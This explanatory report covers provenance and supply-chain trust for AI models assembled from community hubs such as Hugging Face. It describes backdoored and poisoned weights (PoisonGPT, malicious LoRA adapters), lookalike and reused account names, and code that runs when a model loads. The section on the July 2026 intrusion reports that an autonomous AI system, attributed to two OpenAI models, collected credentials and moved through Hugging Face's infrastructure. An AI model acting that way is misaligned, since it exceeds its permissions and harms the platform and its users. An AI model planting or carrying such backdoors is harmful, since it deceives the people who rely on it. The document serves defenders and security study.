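# Provenance and supply-chain trust for AI models assembled from community hubs

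## Community model hubs and the components people take from them

A model hub is a public website where anyone can publish and download the files that make up an AI model. Hugging Face is the largest. Alibaba's ModelScope and Civitai, a site mostly for image generators, serve other communities. The files mainly contain the model's weights, the numbers, often billions of them, that are set during training and determine what the model does with an input. Training a large language model from scratch costs more than most developers can afford, so they modify published weights or take weights that someone else has already modified. Many publish the results, which other developers then build on.

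Reusing models and components from a community hub resembles reusing open-source software packages, except that the numbers in a weight file can't be read line by line like source code. A person who wants to know what a downloaded model will do has to test it or rely on knowing who made it and from what. Supply-chain trust for AI models concerns how much people can learn from these two kinds of evidence.

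Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, counted 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026. A crawl by Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, had returned 2,669,509 on 28 February, so the hub grew by roughly 2,200 repositories a day between those dates. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), which summarises the company's own mid-year figures, reports that 85.6% of models have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads and that 1.5% of repositories receive 99.2% of all downloads. Among 967,002 repositories that were at least six months old and held at least 300 MiB of files, Wu and colleagues found that only 66,909, about 7%, had two or more likes. Even if popularity indicates quality, developers can't rely on it to assess most components.

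### What a repository contains

A repository is a folder with a version history. The weight files take up nearly all of its space. A short configuration file specifies the number of layers, their width, and the architecture the software should build before it loads the weights. A tokenizer file holds the vocabulary, a list of word fragments (tokens) with a number for each. The software cuts text into these fragments and passes their numbers to the model. With the wrong tokenizer, the same weights produce gibberish because a given number, such as 5,012, stands for a different fragment.

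Chat models also need a chat template, a small program written in the templating language Jinja2. A language model only continues a single run of text, so the template flattens a conversation, with its speakers and turns, into that form. Düzgün explains that software runs the template before every reply to build the exact text the model reads. Publishers put the template in its own file or in the tokenizer's configuration. It looks like a formatting detail and is easy to overlook.

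The model card is a README file that serves as the repository's front page. It contains prose and, optionally, a header with metadata such as the licence, task and training data. One metadata field, base_model, names the model from which this one was derived. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used such metadata to study family trees across 1.86 million models, though an entry in the field is only as reliable as the publisher who supplied it. Some repositories also include Python files, usually because the standard libraries do not yet support the model's architecture. The user's machine has to run those files to load the model.

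Weights come in three common formats. PyTorch, the library in which most researchers train models, has traditionally saved them with Python's pickle module. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) notes that a pickle file can run arbitrary code on the machine that opens it. The safetensors format has no room for code. Its header lists the tensors (arrays of numbers), the numbers follow, and the loader stops with an error if the listed tensors do not fill the file exactly. GGUF is the format of llama.cpp, a program for running language models on ordinary computers. A single GGUF file contains the weights, tokenizer, chat template and settings, so a user needs nothing else from the repository.

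### Adapters

A base model is the starting point for someone else's modification. The simplest modification is fine-tuning, which continues training on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, and the result is as large a download as the original. An adapter is a small add-on that achieves much of the same effect.

Nearly all adapters for language models are of one kind, LoRA, short for Low-Rank Adaptation. Take one weight matrix W of the base model, with d rows and k columns. The developer freezes W and trains two thin matrices beside it: B, with d rows and r columns, and A, with r rows and k columns. The adapted matrix is

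W′ = W + (α/r)BA

The product BA has the same shape as W, so it can be added to W, but its rank is at most r, meaning that each of its columns is a mixture of the same r columns of B. The constant α scales the change. If W is 4096 by 4096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, B and A together hold 131,072, which is less than 1% of that.

Each of the 32 layers in Meta's Llama-2-7B has several 4,096-by-4,096 matrices. A LoRA that adapts two of them per layer at rank 16 contains 8.4 million numbers, or about 17 MB at two bytes each. Lower ranks give smaller files. *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the size of a LoRA for this model as about 10 MB, compared with 14 GB for the model itself.

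A user can keep the adapter as a separate file and switch it on when needed, and several popular serving programs can swap adapters while running. The user can also fuse the adapter into the model by computing the combined weights W′ once and saving them. The adapter can then no longer be inspected separately, and the new weights look like those of any other full model.

The small size also affects whom people are willing to download from. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRATK*, point to a common objection to research on malicious models: why would anyone pick a random user's language model when tested ones from Meta or Alibaba are free? Their answer is that people do try random users' adapters, because a trial costs almost nothing and the adapter may improve a task they care about. That seems right, and the number of shared adapters at least shows a large supply. The *LoRATK* authors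 inspected the configuration files of the adapters that people had shared for four popular base models, as of 8 May 2025:

| Base model | Shared adapters | Of which LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-hf | 1,909 | 1,836 (96%) |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 936 | 896 (96%) |
| Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 850 | 783 (92%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 848 | 796 (94%) |

Counts for 2026 are available by organisation in *hf derivatives monthly*, a dataset on the hub. It lists 134,553 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen models, including 94,320 adapters. The table is undated, but its Qwen total falls between the 113,000 that Hugging Face (2026) reported in March and the 151,448 in the August figures. Across its twenty organisations, adapters make up about 226,000 of 424,000 derivatives, or 53%. The share ranges from 97% for Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators, to almost zero for some organisations,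 with Meta at 34%. These totals cover every model an organisation has released, so they cannot be compared with the 2025 counts for single models to calculate growth. The dataset also shows zero merges in every row, more likely because of how it sorts repositories than because there were no merges.

### Merges, transplants and quantized copies

Suppose two people fine-tune the same base on different data. Write θ for all the weights of a model in one long list. Each fine-tune differs from the base by a list of the same length, its task vector:

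τᵢ = θᵢ − θ_base

A merge adds the task vectors of several models back onto the base, each scaled by a coefficient λᵢ, usually between 0 and 1:

θ = θ_base + Σ λᵢτᵢ

Suppose a toy model has three weights, (0.50, −0.20, 1.00). The first fine-tune ends at (0.70, −0.20, 0.90) and the second at (0.40, 0.20, 1.00), so the task vectors are (0.20, 0, −0.10) and (−0.10, 0.40, 0). With both coefficients at 0.5, the merged model is (0.55, 0.00, 0.95). The fine-tunes changed the first weight in opposite directions, so their changes partly cancel and the weight rises by only 0.05. Each of the other two weights was changed by only one fine-tune, and the merged model keeps half of that change.

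Coefficients of 0.5 make this a simple average. *BadMerging* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) surveys the other methods in use. Task arithmetic sets every coefficient to 0.3 regardless of the number of models, which gives (0.53, −0.08, 0.97) with the toy numbers. Ties-Merging first trims the task vectors and resolves sign conflicts like the one on the first weight. AdaMerging gives each layer its own coefficients and tunes them on unlabelled examples. All of these methods need models of the same architecture that started from the same pre-trained weights. Simple averaging and task arithmetic need no training data, so anyone with enough disk space can publish a merge of strangers' models.

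An adapter fits the same scheme, since (α/r)BA is the task vector for the matrix it modifies, and people also merge adapters with one another. Infinitely many combinations of task vectors add up to the same total, so the merged weights alone are not enough to determine how many models were merged or who made them.

A transplant moves parts from one model into another without averaging them. In layer stacking, somebody copies whole layers and puts them in sequence, for instance layers 1 to 24 of one 32-layer model followed by layers 9 to 32 of another. The result is a 48-layer model that nobody has trained as a whole. This can work because neighbouring layers exchange lists of numbers with the same length and fairly similar content, though the joints often need further training.

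A vocabulary transplant replaces a model's tokenizer and its embedding table, which holds one vector for each token. Tokens in both the old and new vocabularies keep their existing vectors. The transplanting tool has to create vectors for tokens that are only in the new vocabulary. It typically does this by mixing the vectors of shared tokens, using the embedding table of the model that the new tokenizer comes from to choose the proportions. Developers transplant vocabularies so that two models from different makers can work with the same tokens, which some methods of combining models or speeding them up require.

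Quantized copies are the most ordinary of these products and among the most useful. Developers usually publish large models with 16 bits per weight. A quantizer divides the weights into small blocks, picks a scale for each block, and rounds every weight to one of a few multiples of that scale (sixteen, if it uses four bits). With a scale of 0.1, a weight of 0.237 becomes the integer 2, and the software reads it back as 0.2. The copy behaves much like the original and fits on far cheaper hardware. In *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, Willison (2026) ran a 125-billion-parameter model on a desktop machine from a 72.5 GB copy, where 16-bit weights would have taken 250 GB. The copy came from Unsloth, a third party that publishes quantized builds of other people's models. Because rounding changes the weights, users can't verify such a copy by comparing it byte for byte with the maker's own files.

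### An assembled model

An invented case shows how these pieces pile up. A medical practice in Utrecht wants a model that drafts letters to patients in Dutch, and wants to run it on its own computer so that the records stay in the building. Somebody at the practice searches the hub and finds Heron-GGUF. Behind that one file stand six components from five publishers:

| Component | Publisher | What it is |
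|---|---|---|
| Heron-Base | a laboratory | The base model: 8 billion weights, with a tokenizer and a chat template |
| Heron-Med | a university group | A full fine-tune of Heron-Base on medical questions |
| Heron-Dutch | a hobbyist | A full fine-tune of Heron-Base on Dutch text |
| Heron-Merge | the same hobbyist | Heron-Base plus half of each fine-tune's task vector |
| Letter-LoRA | an anonymous account | An adapter for formal letters, trained on Heron-Base |
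| Heron-GGUF | a conversion account | Heron-Merge with Letter-LoRA fused in, quantized to about five bits per weight |

In one line, with Q for the rounding:

θ_GGUF = Q(θ_base + 0.5τ_Med + 0.5τ_Dutch + (α/r)BA)

The last term applies only to the matrices that Letter-LoRA modifies. The practice downloads about 5 GB from the fifth publisher and may never have heard of the other four. The model card lists Heron-Merge in its base_model field and doesn't mention Letter-LoRA. The adapter's author trained it against Heron-Base, but it has been fused into Heron-Merge. The shapes match, so the fusing ran without an error, but it is unclear whether anyone tried out the combination. The tokenizer is still the laboratory's, while the chat template is whatever the conversion account wrote into the file.

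Long chains of derivation account for a minority of use. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) attributes 7% of downloads to models that have been through two or more rounds of derivation. The last step, conversion by an outsider, is common. The AI Wire reports that Qwen itself had published 54 of the 28,531 GGUF conversions of its models. A family of merged reasoning models is a case closer to Heron. *Darwin Family* (2026) reports about 33,000 downloads from its makers' own repositories by 22 April 2026, and about 63,600 through other people's copies, mostly GGUF files. About two thirds of the downloads of those merges therefore came through someone other than their makers. Download counts include automated retrievals, so they overstate the number of people. Across the whole hub, Hugging Face reports that independent developers' share of downloads rose from 17% before 2022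 to 39% in 2025, much of it for quantized and adapted versions of base models.

Any of Heron's five publishers could have added something the practice would not want. The most researched example is the backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. Suppose the hobbyist trained Heron-Dutch to recommend one brand of painkiller whenever a letter mentions a certain village. The village's name would be the trigger. The model would handle every other letter normally, so a test that never mentions the village would not reveal the backdoor. *LoRATK* notes that triggers in language models can be keywords, short phrases or rare strings of tokens. In image classifiers the usual trigger is a small visual pattern. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a speed-limit sign that a model mistakes for a stop sign once the pattern is on it. A backdoor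 needs no code in the file because it is in the weights, so safetensors preserves it just as pickle does.

Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker intended. If the practice drafted 200 letters that mention the village and 180 of them recommended the brand, the rate would be 90%. This rate means little without the same measurement on ordinary inputs, because a model that recommended the brand in every letter would score 100% without hiding anything. The rate also applies only to the weights it was measured on. Heron-Merge contains only half of the hobbyist's task vector, and the adapter and rounding then change the weights further, so a rate of 90% in Heron-Dutch could become almost any other number in the Heron-GGUF file the practice opens.

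## Integrity, authenticity, provenance and safety as separate claims

Before Heron-GGUF drafts its first letter to a patient, somebody at the practice in Utrecht has to decide whether to trust it. Trusting a downloaded file means accepting four claims:

- Integrity: the files the practice received are the files that somebody published at that address, bit for bit.
- Authenticity: the party named as the publisher did publish these files.
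- Provenance: there is a record of who made the component, from what and how, and the record is true of these files.
- Safety: in the use the practice intends, neither loading the component nor running it on any input it will meet does something the practice would not accept.

Only integrity can be checked by calculation alone. The hash function SHA-256, for example, turns a file of any length into a 256-bit number called its digest. Changing a single bit of a 5 GB file produces an entirely different digest, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same digest as the first. If the practice's copy has the digest that the publisher announced, it is the publisher's file. This check depends on getting the announced digest from a trustworthy source. If the digest is on the same web page as the file, anyone who can replace the file can probably replace the digest too.

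Safety has no comparable test because a safety claim covers every input the model will receive. If the village name that triggers the painkiller advice appears in one in 10,000 letters, a test on 1,000 randomly chosen letters has a 90% chance of missing it.

None of the four claims implies the next. Suppose the laboratory behind Heron-Base uses the account HeronLab, and somebody else registers HeronLabs and uploads an altered copy there. The practice downloads that copy and finds that its digest matches the one on the page, so the file is intact even though it comes from an impostor.

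Heron-GGUF is authentic, since the conversion account did publish it, but much of its history is unknown. The model card doesn't mention Letter-LoRA, and only that adapter's anonymous author knows which letters it was trained on. A better record wouldn't show that the model is safe either. The hobbyist could truthfully list every dataset behind Heron-Dutch without noticing that a stranger had planted the painkiller examples in one of them. The record could help someone find those examples, but they would still have to read the data.

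Some of these claims depend on others. If anyone alters a file after publication, the named party did not publish the altered version, so both integrity and authenticity fail. A provenance record is useless for any file other than the one it describes. But safety can hold even when authenticity fails, because an impostor may upload an exact copy of a safe model.

The hub's protections each support one or two of these claims. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse in the Hugging Face* (2023) lists upload permissions and organisation verification, which support authenticity. It also lists downloading by commit hash (the identifier of one exact version of a repository), which supports integrity, and model cards, which can record a model's provenance. The study found these protections incomplete or not widely adopted.

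### Lookalikes and inflated popularity

In May 2026, a fake copy of the page for OpenAI's Privacy Filter reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), by the security company HiddenLayer, describes the attack. The attacker copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's own PDF. The instructions differed only in telling users to run a script. On Windows, the script installed an infostealer, a program that collects saved passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. Users had to run this script themselves, whereas some software automatically runs a model's custom code while loading the model.

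The repository received about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers both figures almost certainly inflated, and the names of the accounts that liked it are good evidence of this. Of the 667 names, 504 were a first name, a last name and three digits, 153 were an adjective, a noun and four digits, and only ten fit neither pattern.

Few honest publishers could compete with that on a hub where, as Wu and colleagues found, even two likes are rare. Anyone who controls a few hundred automated accounts can outdo nearly all of them in an afternoon, and a program can generate downloads as easily as a person can. The trending list then shows the repository to real users, whose downloads raise the count further. Popularity that builds up over years among people who report problems is some evidence in a repository's favor, but popularity gained in a day is almost none.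 The inflated count also makes it impossible to say how many people the attack reached.

An integrity check would not have helped, because the hub appears to have delivered the files just as the attacker had uploaded them. The script also fetched its instructions from an outside address, so the attacker could change what ran on victims' machines without changing the repository, and the files' digests would still have matched.

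HiddenLayer traced a nearly identical script to six repositories under another account, anthfu. The account name did not resemble any laboratory's, but the attacker used familiar model names, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and labels that hub users would recognise, such as "Merged" and "GGUF". A full name on Hugging Face consists of an account name and a model name, separated by a slash, and only the account name has to be unique. Anyone can publish a DeepSeek-V4-Pro under their own account, so the model name, which attracts users' attention, does not identify who published the files.

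In an older demonstration, *PoisonGPT* (2023), Huynh and Hardouin changed the model's weights. They edited GPT-J-6B, a language model from the research group EleutherAI, to answer that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing, adds a rank-one matrix to existing weights, the same form of change as an adapter with r = 1. They uploaded the edited model under the account name EleuterAI, without the "h".

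The edited model's accuracy on ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language, differed from the original's by 0.1%. Huynh and Hardouin conclude that a hub could not screen out such models with benchmarks. The test is weak, since questions about toxic language are unlikely to reveal a false claim about the moon landing. The conclusion still holds, because whoever edits a model can choose a fact that the popular benchmarks don't cover.

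According to an account in the AI Incident Database, the page carried a notice that it was not the real EleutherAI but didn't mention the edit, so a reader could have learned that the name was false without learning that the model had been altered to state a false fact. After Hugging Face disabled the repository, Huynh and Hardouin offered the model under the name of their own company, Mithril Security. The model was built to give a false answer, but that copy is authentic, and it is as well documented as almost anything on the hub because its makers have published the base model, the editing method and the code.

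Huynh and Hardouin thought impersonation was the easier part of the problem, because a user has to misread the name and only EleutherAI's administrators can upload under the correct one. They worried more that nobody could link a set of weights to the data and algorithm that produced it. They argued that publishing the whole training process would not solve this, because randomness in hardware and software keeps others from reproducing the same weights. Their company was building a tool to prove this link cryptographically, so they had a commercial interest in the argument. Such a proof would establish provenance but not safety, since a model trained on poisoned data would also pass.

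In 2025, a team from two Chinese universities looked for squatting on Hugging Face, which is the use of a name close to a well-known one. It compared 1,020,755 models with the 100 most downloaded and identified 1,574 as potentially malicious squatting. About 164 of these (10.4%) had suspicious and harmful characteristics. The team also found squatting patterns in 302 of 127,011 organisation names, with explicit malicious intent in 14 or 15 of the 302 (4.8%).

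The 1,574 names are best treated as leads to investigate, since about nine in ten showed no further sign of harm. The list is also incomplete because the comparison covers only imitations of the 100 most downloaded models. It misses imitations of less popular models, including releases too new to have many downloads, as Privacy Filter may have been.

Lookalike names are hard to detect automatically. One common measure, edit distance, counts the characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one name into another. EleuterAI is one edit away from EleutherAI, but Open-OSS is four away from OpenAI, and many unrelated names are that close. *TypoSmart* (2025), a study of ordinary software registries, lists a high rate of false alarms among the weaknesses of existing methods. It also covers stealth squatting, in which a lookalike is harmless at first but may turn malicious later,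 so even a clean inspection of the other 1,410 models would not have ruled out later harm.

*I see models being a whole other thing* (2023) observes that a small change to a package name is a sign of squatting in ordinary software, and concludes that conventional checks will catch only some cases of squatting among models. Legitimate models can also have nearly identical names. For example, Meta published both Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, whose names differ by two characters.

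Software agents that download components for their users can also get names wrong. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) reports that six language models named the wrong owner 92.4% of the time when asked about recent GitHub repositories.

### Account names that change hands

A user can also type a model's correct name and get a model from a different publisher. When somebody deletes a Hugging Face account, anyone can register its name. Saraf and Balassiano (2025) explored the consequences in *Model Namespace Reuse*, written for Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

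Suppose the university group behind Heron-Med deletes its account, UniMed. Programs that request UniMed/Heron-Med get an error, and their owners will probably notice. If a stranger then registers UniMed and uploads a model called Heron-Med, the programs start working again with the stranger's model.

A transfer of ownership is more dangerous because users never see an error. If the group moves its models to a new account before deleting the old one, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so nobody has to change any code. The redirect continues after the old account is deleted, but if a stranger registers the old name and recreates the model there, the redirect stops and the hub serves the stranger's files.

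Saraf and Balassiano tried this on two cloud services that let customers deploy models directly from Hugging Face. In Google's Vertex AI, they found models that Google had marked as verified even though their authors' accounts no longer existed. They registered one of the account names, uploaded a model containing their own code, and deployed it through Vertex AI. The code ran and gave them access to the container serving the model. The same approach worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where it gave them the endpoint's permissions. They later removed their code from the repositories.

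A search of GitHub also found thousands of projects, some well known, that refer to models whose account names anyone could claim. Kaggle, Google's data-science site, also listed several such models. Someone who uses a cloud catalogue may therefore receive an impostor's model without visiting Hugging Face.

Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now scans daily for models whose authors have disappeared and blocks those models from being deployed. When Saraf and Balassiano published in September 2025, they wrote that the wider risk remained.

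They recommend that developers pin a model, which means requesting a specific commit as well as the name. Git, the version-control system behind the hub's repositories, computes a commit's identifier from its contents and history. A stranger who starts a new repository under an old name can't recreate the old commit, so a pinned request should fail instead of delivering the stranger's model. They also recommend that developers check important models and keep private copies of them, and search their own code for names that have become available. Pinning keeps a program on the version its developer chose, even if that version contains a backdoor.

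### The hub as the root of trust

A program that requests a pinned commit still relies on the hub to send the right files, unless it recomputes the hashes itself. The hub also decides who owns a name, records who uploaded what and when, and displays the digests. Security engineers call such a party the root of trust, because the other checks depend on it and nothing within the system checks it.

In July 2026 an autonomous AI system entered Hugging Face's production infrastructure through a malicious dataset, collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). DW reported that OpenAI attributed the break-in to two of its own models.

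In its 16 July disclosure, the company wrote that it had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces, the small applications that users host on the hub. It described its own container images and published software packages as "verified clean". The second statement is stronger, because verifying a file means comparing it with a version known to be good. A company can keep or rebuild such versions of its own software, but checking millions of other people's repositories this way would require a list of digests stored where the intruder could not have changed it. In the disclosure, the company neither mentioned such a list nor described how it searched. The statement about models can reasonably be read to mean that investigators looked for signs of tampering and saw none.

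Hugging Face also published this finding early, while it was still assessing the effects on partners and customers. A blog post, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, traces how the public account changed afterwards. A technical report on 27 July added findings about internal access and customer content, and later edits corrected the reported length of the campaign and the description of the datasets. Such revisions are normal in an investigation, and they are a reason to treat the first week's conclusions as provisional.

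Even if the finding is correct, it covers only integrity, and only tampering by this intruder. A backdoored adapter uploaded in June would have come through the incident unchanged and just as dangerous. The fakes under anthfu's account would also have counted as untampered if they had still been online.

Some users could have checked their own models. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* puts the intruder's first action at 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last at 14:14 UTC on 13 July. If the practice in Utrecht had downloaded Heron-GGUF on 1 July, it could have downloaded the file again on 14 July and compared the digests. A match would mean that the hub was serving the same file as before the intrusion. If the digests differed, the practice could ask the publisher whether it had released an update, which would be the innocent explanation.

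The practice could have kept just the old file's digest, which takes one command to compute. Without the file or its digest, it would have needed a reference from outside the hub, such as a colleague's earlier copy, an identical upload on ModelScope or a digest on the publisher's website. A cryptographic signature from the publisher serves the same purpose. For a model that first appeared between 9 and 13 July, the only independent copy may have been on the publisher's disk. Comparing a download with the digest displayed on Hugging Face would have ruled out little more than a damaged download.

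### Nvidia's purchase

Nvidia, one of the largest publishers on Hugging Face's hub, may soon own the company. On 3 September 2026 Huang (2026), who runs the chipmaker, announced in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. On 4 December EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported that the companies still aim to close the sale in the first half of 2027 and that regulators have yet to clear it. The US Justice Department is asking whether the deal would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use Hugging Face to hurt rivals, according to Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*.

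Huang promises that the hub will stay open to models from every developer and that nobody will need Nvidia's chips to use it. *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026), published by Inside the Suits, a site that tracks executives' promises, lists four such commitments, all about access and competition. Three of them also appear in Nvidia's filing with the US securities regulator, and none falls due before the acquisition closes. In his announcement, Huang expresses a general hope of improving the platform's safety, but he makes no commitment about who may claim a deleted account's name, who inside the company can alter a repository, or how soon users will hear of the next intrusion.

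noze's *NVIDIA acquires Hugging Face* points to a dependency that makes these omissions matter: the hub's address is written into its download library as the default. A developer who types a model's name therefore leaves it to Hugging Face to decide which files the name refers to. After the sale, that decision would rest with a subsidiary of Nvidia, which has released more than 500 models on the hub and calls itself the largest contributor of open models and data there. The same group would keep the register of names, rank the repositories and compete with other publishers for a place in the ranking.

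Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told CNBC that the aim is to keep running an "independently neutral platform" within Nvidia, DW reported. A year earlier, according to Fortune (2026), the founders reportedly turned down a $500 million investment because it would have made Nvidia the largest minority shareholder and they wanted to stay independent.

There is no evidence that Nvidia would misuse its position, and the sale itself won't change any files or digests. Users who keep their own copies and digests can detect a changed file no matter who owns the hub. Everyone else will rely on Nvidia instead of Hugging Face's current owners.

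### The cases against the four claims

"Held" means that nobody has reported a failure of that claim.

| Case | Integrity | Authenticity | Provenance | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-OSS/privacy-filter, 2026 | Held, but the script fetched more from outside | Failed: the publisher was not OpenAI | Failed: the card described OpenAI's model | Failed: infostealer |
| PoisonGPT as EleuterAI, 2023 | Held | Failed: lookalike name, with a disclaimer on the page | Failed: no mention of the edit | Failed: planted false fact |
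| PoisonGPT as Mithril Security | Held | Held | Held: base model, method and code are public | Failed, as its makers state |
| Reused account names, 2025 tests | Held | Failed: new owner behind an old name | Failed: existing records described the old model | Failed: the testers' code ran |
| 1,574 possible squatters, 2025 count | Outside the count | In doubt | Outside the count | About 164 suspicious and harmful |
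| Public models after the July 2026 intrusion | No evidence of tampering | Outside the finding | Outside the finding | Outside the finding |

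## Code that runs when a model is loaded

The ordinary command for loading a model can run a stranger's code, whereas users had to run the fake Privacy Filter page's script themselves. The code may be inside the weight file, if that file is a pickle, or in Python files beside it. In 2026, security companies disclosed flaws in two popular loading libraries that let such code run even when users had disabled code execution.

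### How pickle rebuilds an object

A Python program holds a model in memory as a set of objects, mostly tensors and tables of settings. The pickle module saves these objects as a list of instructions for rebuilding them. When Python loads the file, it carries out each instruction before reading the next. Some instructions place a number or a piece of text on a stack. Others look up a function by name or call a function with items from the stack.

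Pickle needs these calls because it has no built-in tensor type. For each matrix of Heron-Med, the file contains the name of a PyTorch function that builds tensors, the matrix's shape, the location of its numbers, and an instruction to call the function. Programmers can save their own types of object the same way, by writing a `__reduce__` method that returns a function and its inputs. The format does not limit the choice of function, so a file can also call one that runs operating-system commands.

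A command embedded in a pickle file runs while Python is still reading the file, so loading the file to check whether it is safe runs the command. The file's remaining instructions can still rebuild a working model, in which case the user sees nothing unusual.

A command hidden in a pickle runs on the computer of whoever loads the file. If the university group's Heron-Med were such a pickle, the command would have run on the hobbyist's computer, because the hobbyist had to load Heron-Med to merge it. The command would not have reached the medical practice in Utrecht, because a merge keeps only the weights. A backdoor is in the weights themselves, so it would pass into the merged model without harming the hobbyist's computer. The hidden command could still harm the practice indirectly. If it copied the hobbyist's access key for the hub, the thief could publish a new Heron-Merge from the hobbyist's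 own account, and checking the publisher's name would not reveal the change.

Safetensors removes this danger from the weight file. For people who still need pickles, PyTorch's loading function has an option called weights_only, which has been on by default since version 2.6. With it on, PyTorch calls only functions on an approved list, such as those that build tensors, and stops with an error if the file contains a name that isn't on the list. The option doesn't protect programs that open pickles directly through Python, which will call whatever function the file specifies. It also blocks some harmless files that have extra objects saved with the weights, and an impatient user can turn it off and try again.

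### Custom model classes

Neither defence covers the Python files in a repository. Most models don't need any, because Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading and running models, already contains the code for common architectures, and the configuration file only has to specify which one to use. A publisher with a new architecture writes it as a Python class, uploads the file and points the configuration to it. The library then downloads the file and runs it with all the permissions of the user loading the model, so the code can read that user's documents and passwords and send them anywhere.

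Transformers is meant to run a model's own code only if the user has set `trust_remote_code` to true. The code is ordinary Python, so a user can read it before deciding, and pinning the commit ensures that the code they read is the code that runs. No setting comparable to `weights_only` lets the code do arithmetic but stops it from opening files or network connections.

Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, measured how many repositories include such code on five platforms. They counted a repository if its tag declared custom code or if it contained a Python file with one of the names that loading libraries recognise. On OpenMMLab, a collection of vision models with its own loading library, they counted everything. They then ran four analysis tools on the code. The last four columns give the share of the repositories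 with custom code in which each tool found something:

| Platform | Repositories | With custom code | Bandit | Semgrep | CodeQL | YARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 2,107,935 | 36,697 (1.7%) | 7.7% | 4.6% | 5.2% | 7.0% |
| OpenCSG | 192,556 | 6,165 (3.2%) | 31.9% | 4.5% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| ModelScope | 68,736 | 3,193 (4.6%) | 6.7% | 15.9% | 5.0% | 6.3% |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 16 (100%) | 75.0% | 12.5% | none | 75.0% |
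| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 26 (100%) | 46.2% | 38.5% | none | 11.5% |

The five platforms together had about 46,000 repositories with custom code. Some are probably duplicates, since OpenCSG copies repositories from other sites in bulk, and a file with a recognised name doesn't prove that the model needs it. But 1.7% understates how often users have to decide whether to turn on trust_remote_code, because some very popular models, including DeepSeek-R1, come with custom code. A developer who has turned the setting on for DeepSeek may well leave it on for the next model.

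Some users also misunderstand the setting. Siddiq and colleagues read 612 discussions on GitHub, Stack Overflow and Hugging Face's forum, and found developers who believed that the setting only allowed the library to load metadata. Others confused it with pinning, and thought that choosing a version of a model also settled whether to trust its code. People who post questions are more likely to be confused, so the study can't show how common these errors are among all users.

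### Vulnerable files and malicious ones

A malicious file contains code that somebody added to do something the user has not agreed to, while a vulnerable file contains code that is harmless as written but that somebody else could exploit. Suppose Heron-Med's Python class downloads a list of medical terms from another repository, without pinning the commit, and runs part of what it receives. The university group means well, but if a stranger takes over that other repository's abandoned account name, the stranger's code will run on the computer of everyone who loads Heron-Med.

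The pickle format allows code to run when a file is loaded, but an ordinary pickle file containing only model weights is neither malicious nor, in this sense, vulnerable. A label such as "unsafe" can mean that a file is malicious, that it is vulnerable, or only that its format allows code, and a user needs to know which before deciding what to do.

The analysis by Siddiq and colleagues mostly concerns vulnerabilities. They first narrowed 128,487 Python files to 67,009 by tracing which functions a program could reach from the files that run at loading. They scanned this code with Bandit, Semgrep and CodeQL, which check for risky coding patterns without running the code. They also used YARA, which compares files with patterns from known malware, with 7,657 rules from public collections.

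Most of the findings behind the high percentages in the table are trivial. On Hugging Face, 78% of Bandit's findings were uses of `assert`, a statement that stops the program if a condition is false. One CodeQL rule, which flags comparisons that could reveal a secret through their timing, produced 98% of that tool's alerts. A likely reason is that language-model code uses the word "token" for a fragment of text, while the rule treats it as a credential. A file format used in 3D design accounted for 83% of YARA's matches. Siddiq and colleagues conclude that YARA mainly found such incidental features and no clear evidence of embedded malware.

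The tools also disagree on how the platforms compare. The share of repositories that Bandit flagged was about four times as high on OpenCSG as on Hugging Face, while the share that Semgrep flagged was almost the same on both, so the figures can't be used to rank the platforms by danger.

Some findings do matter. Semgrep reported 1,737 cases of unsafe deserialization on Hugging Face, mostly code that opens pickles, and 494 uses of `eval`, which runs text as code. So a repository may offer its weights as safetensors while its own Python class still opens a pickle. Bandit found 3,803 downloads from the hub without a pinned version, the weakness in the Heron-Med example.

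### Configuration flaws that defeated the setting

For about six months, the Transformers library could run code from a model repository even when a user had left trust_remote_code off and expected the repository to be treated as data. SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code on a routine model* (2026) reports that the company Pluto Security disclosed the flaw, CVE-2026-4372, on 4 June 2026. If a publisher put a particular value in the configuration file, the standard loading command would run the publisher's code without a warning.

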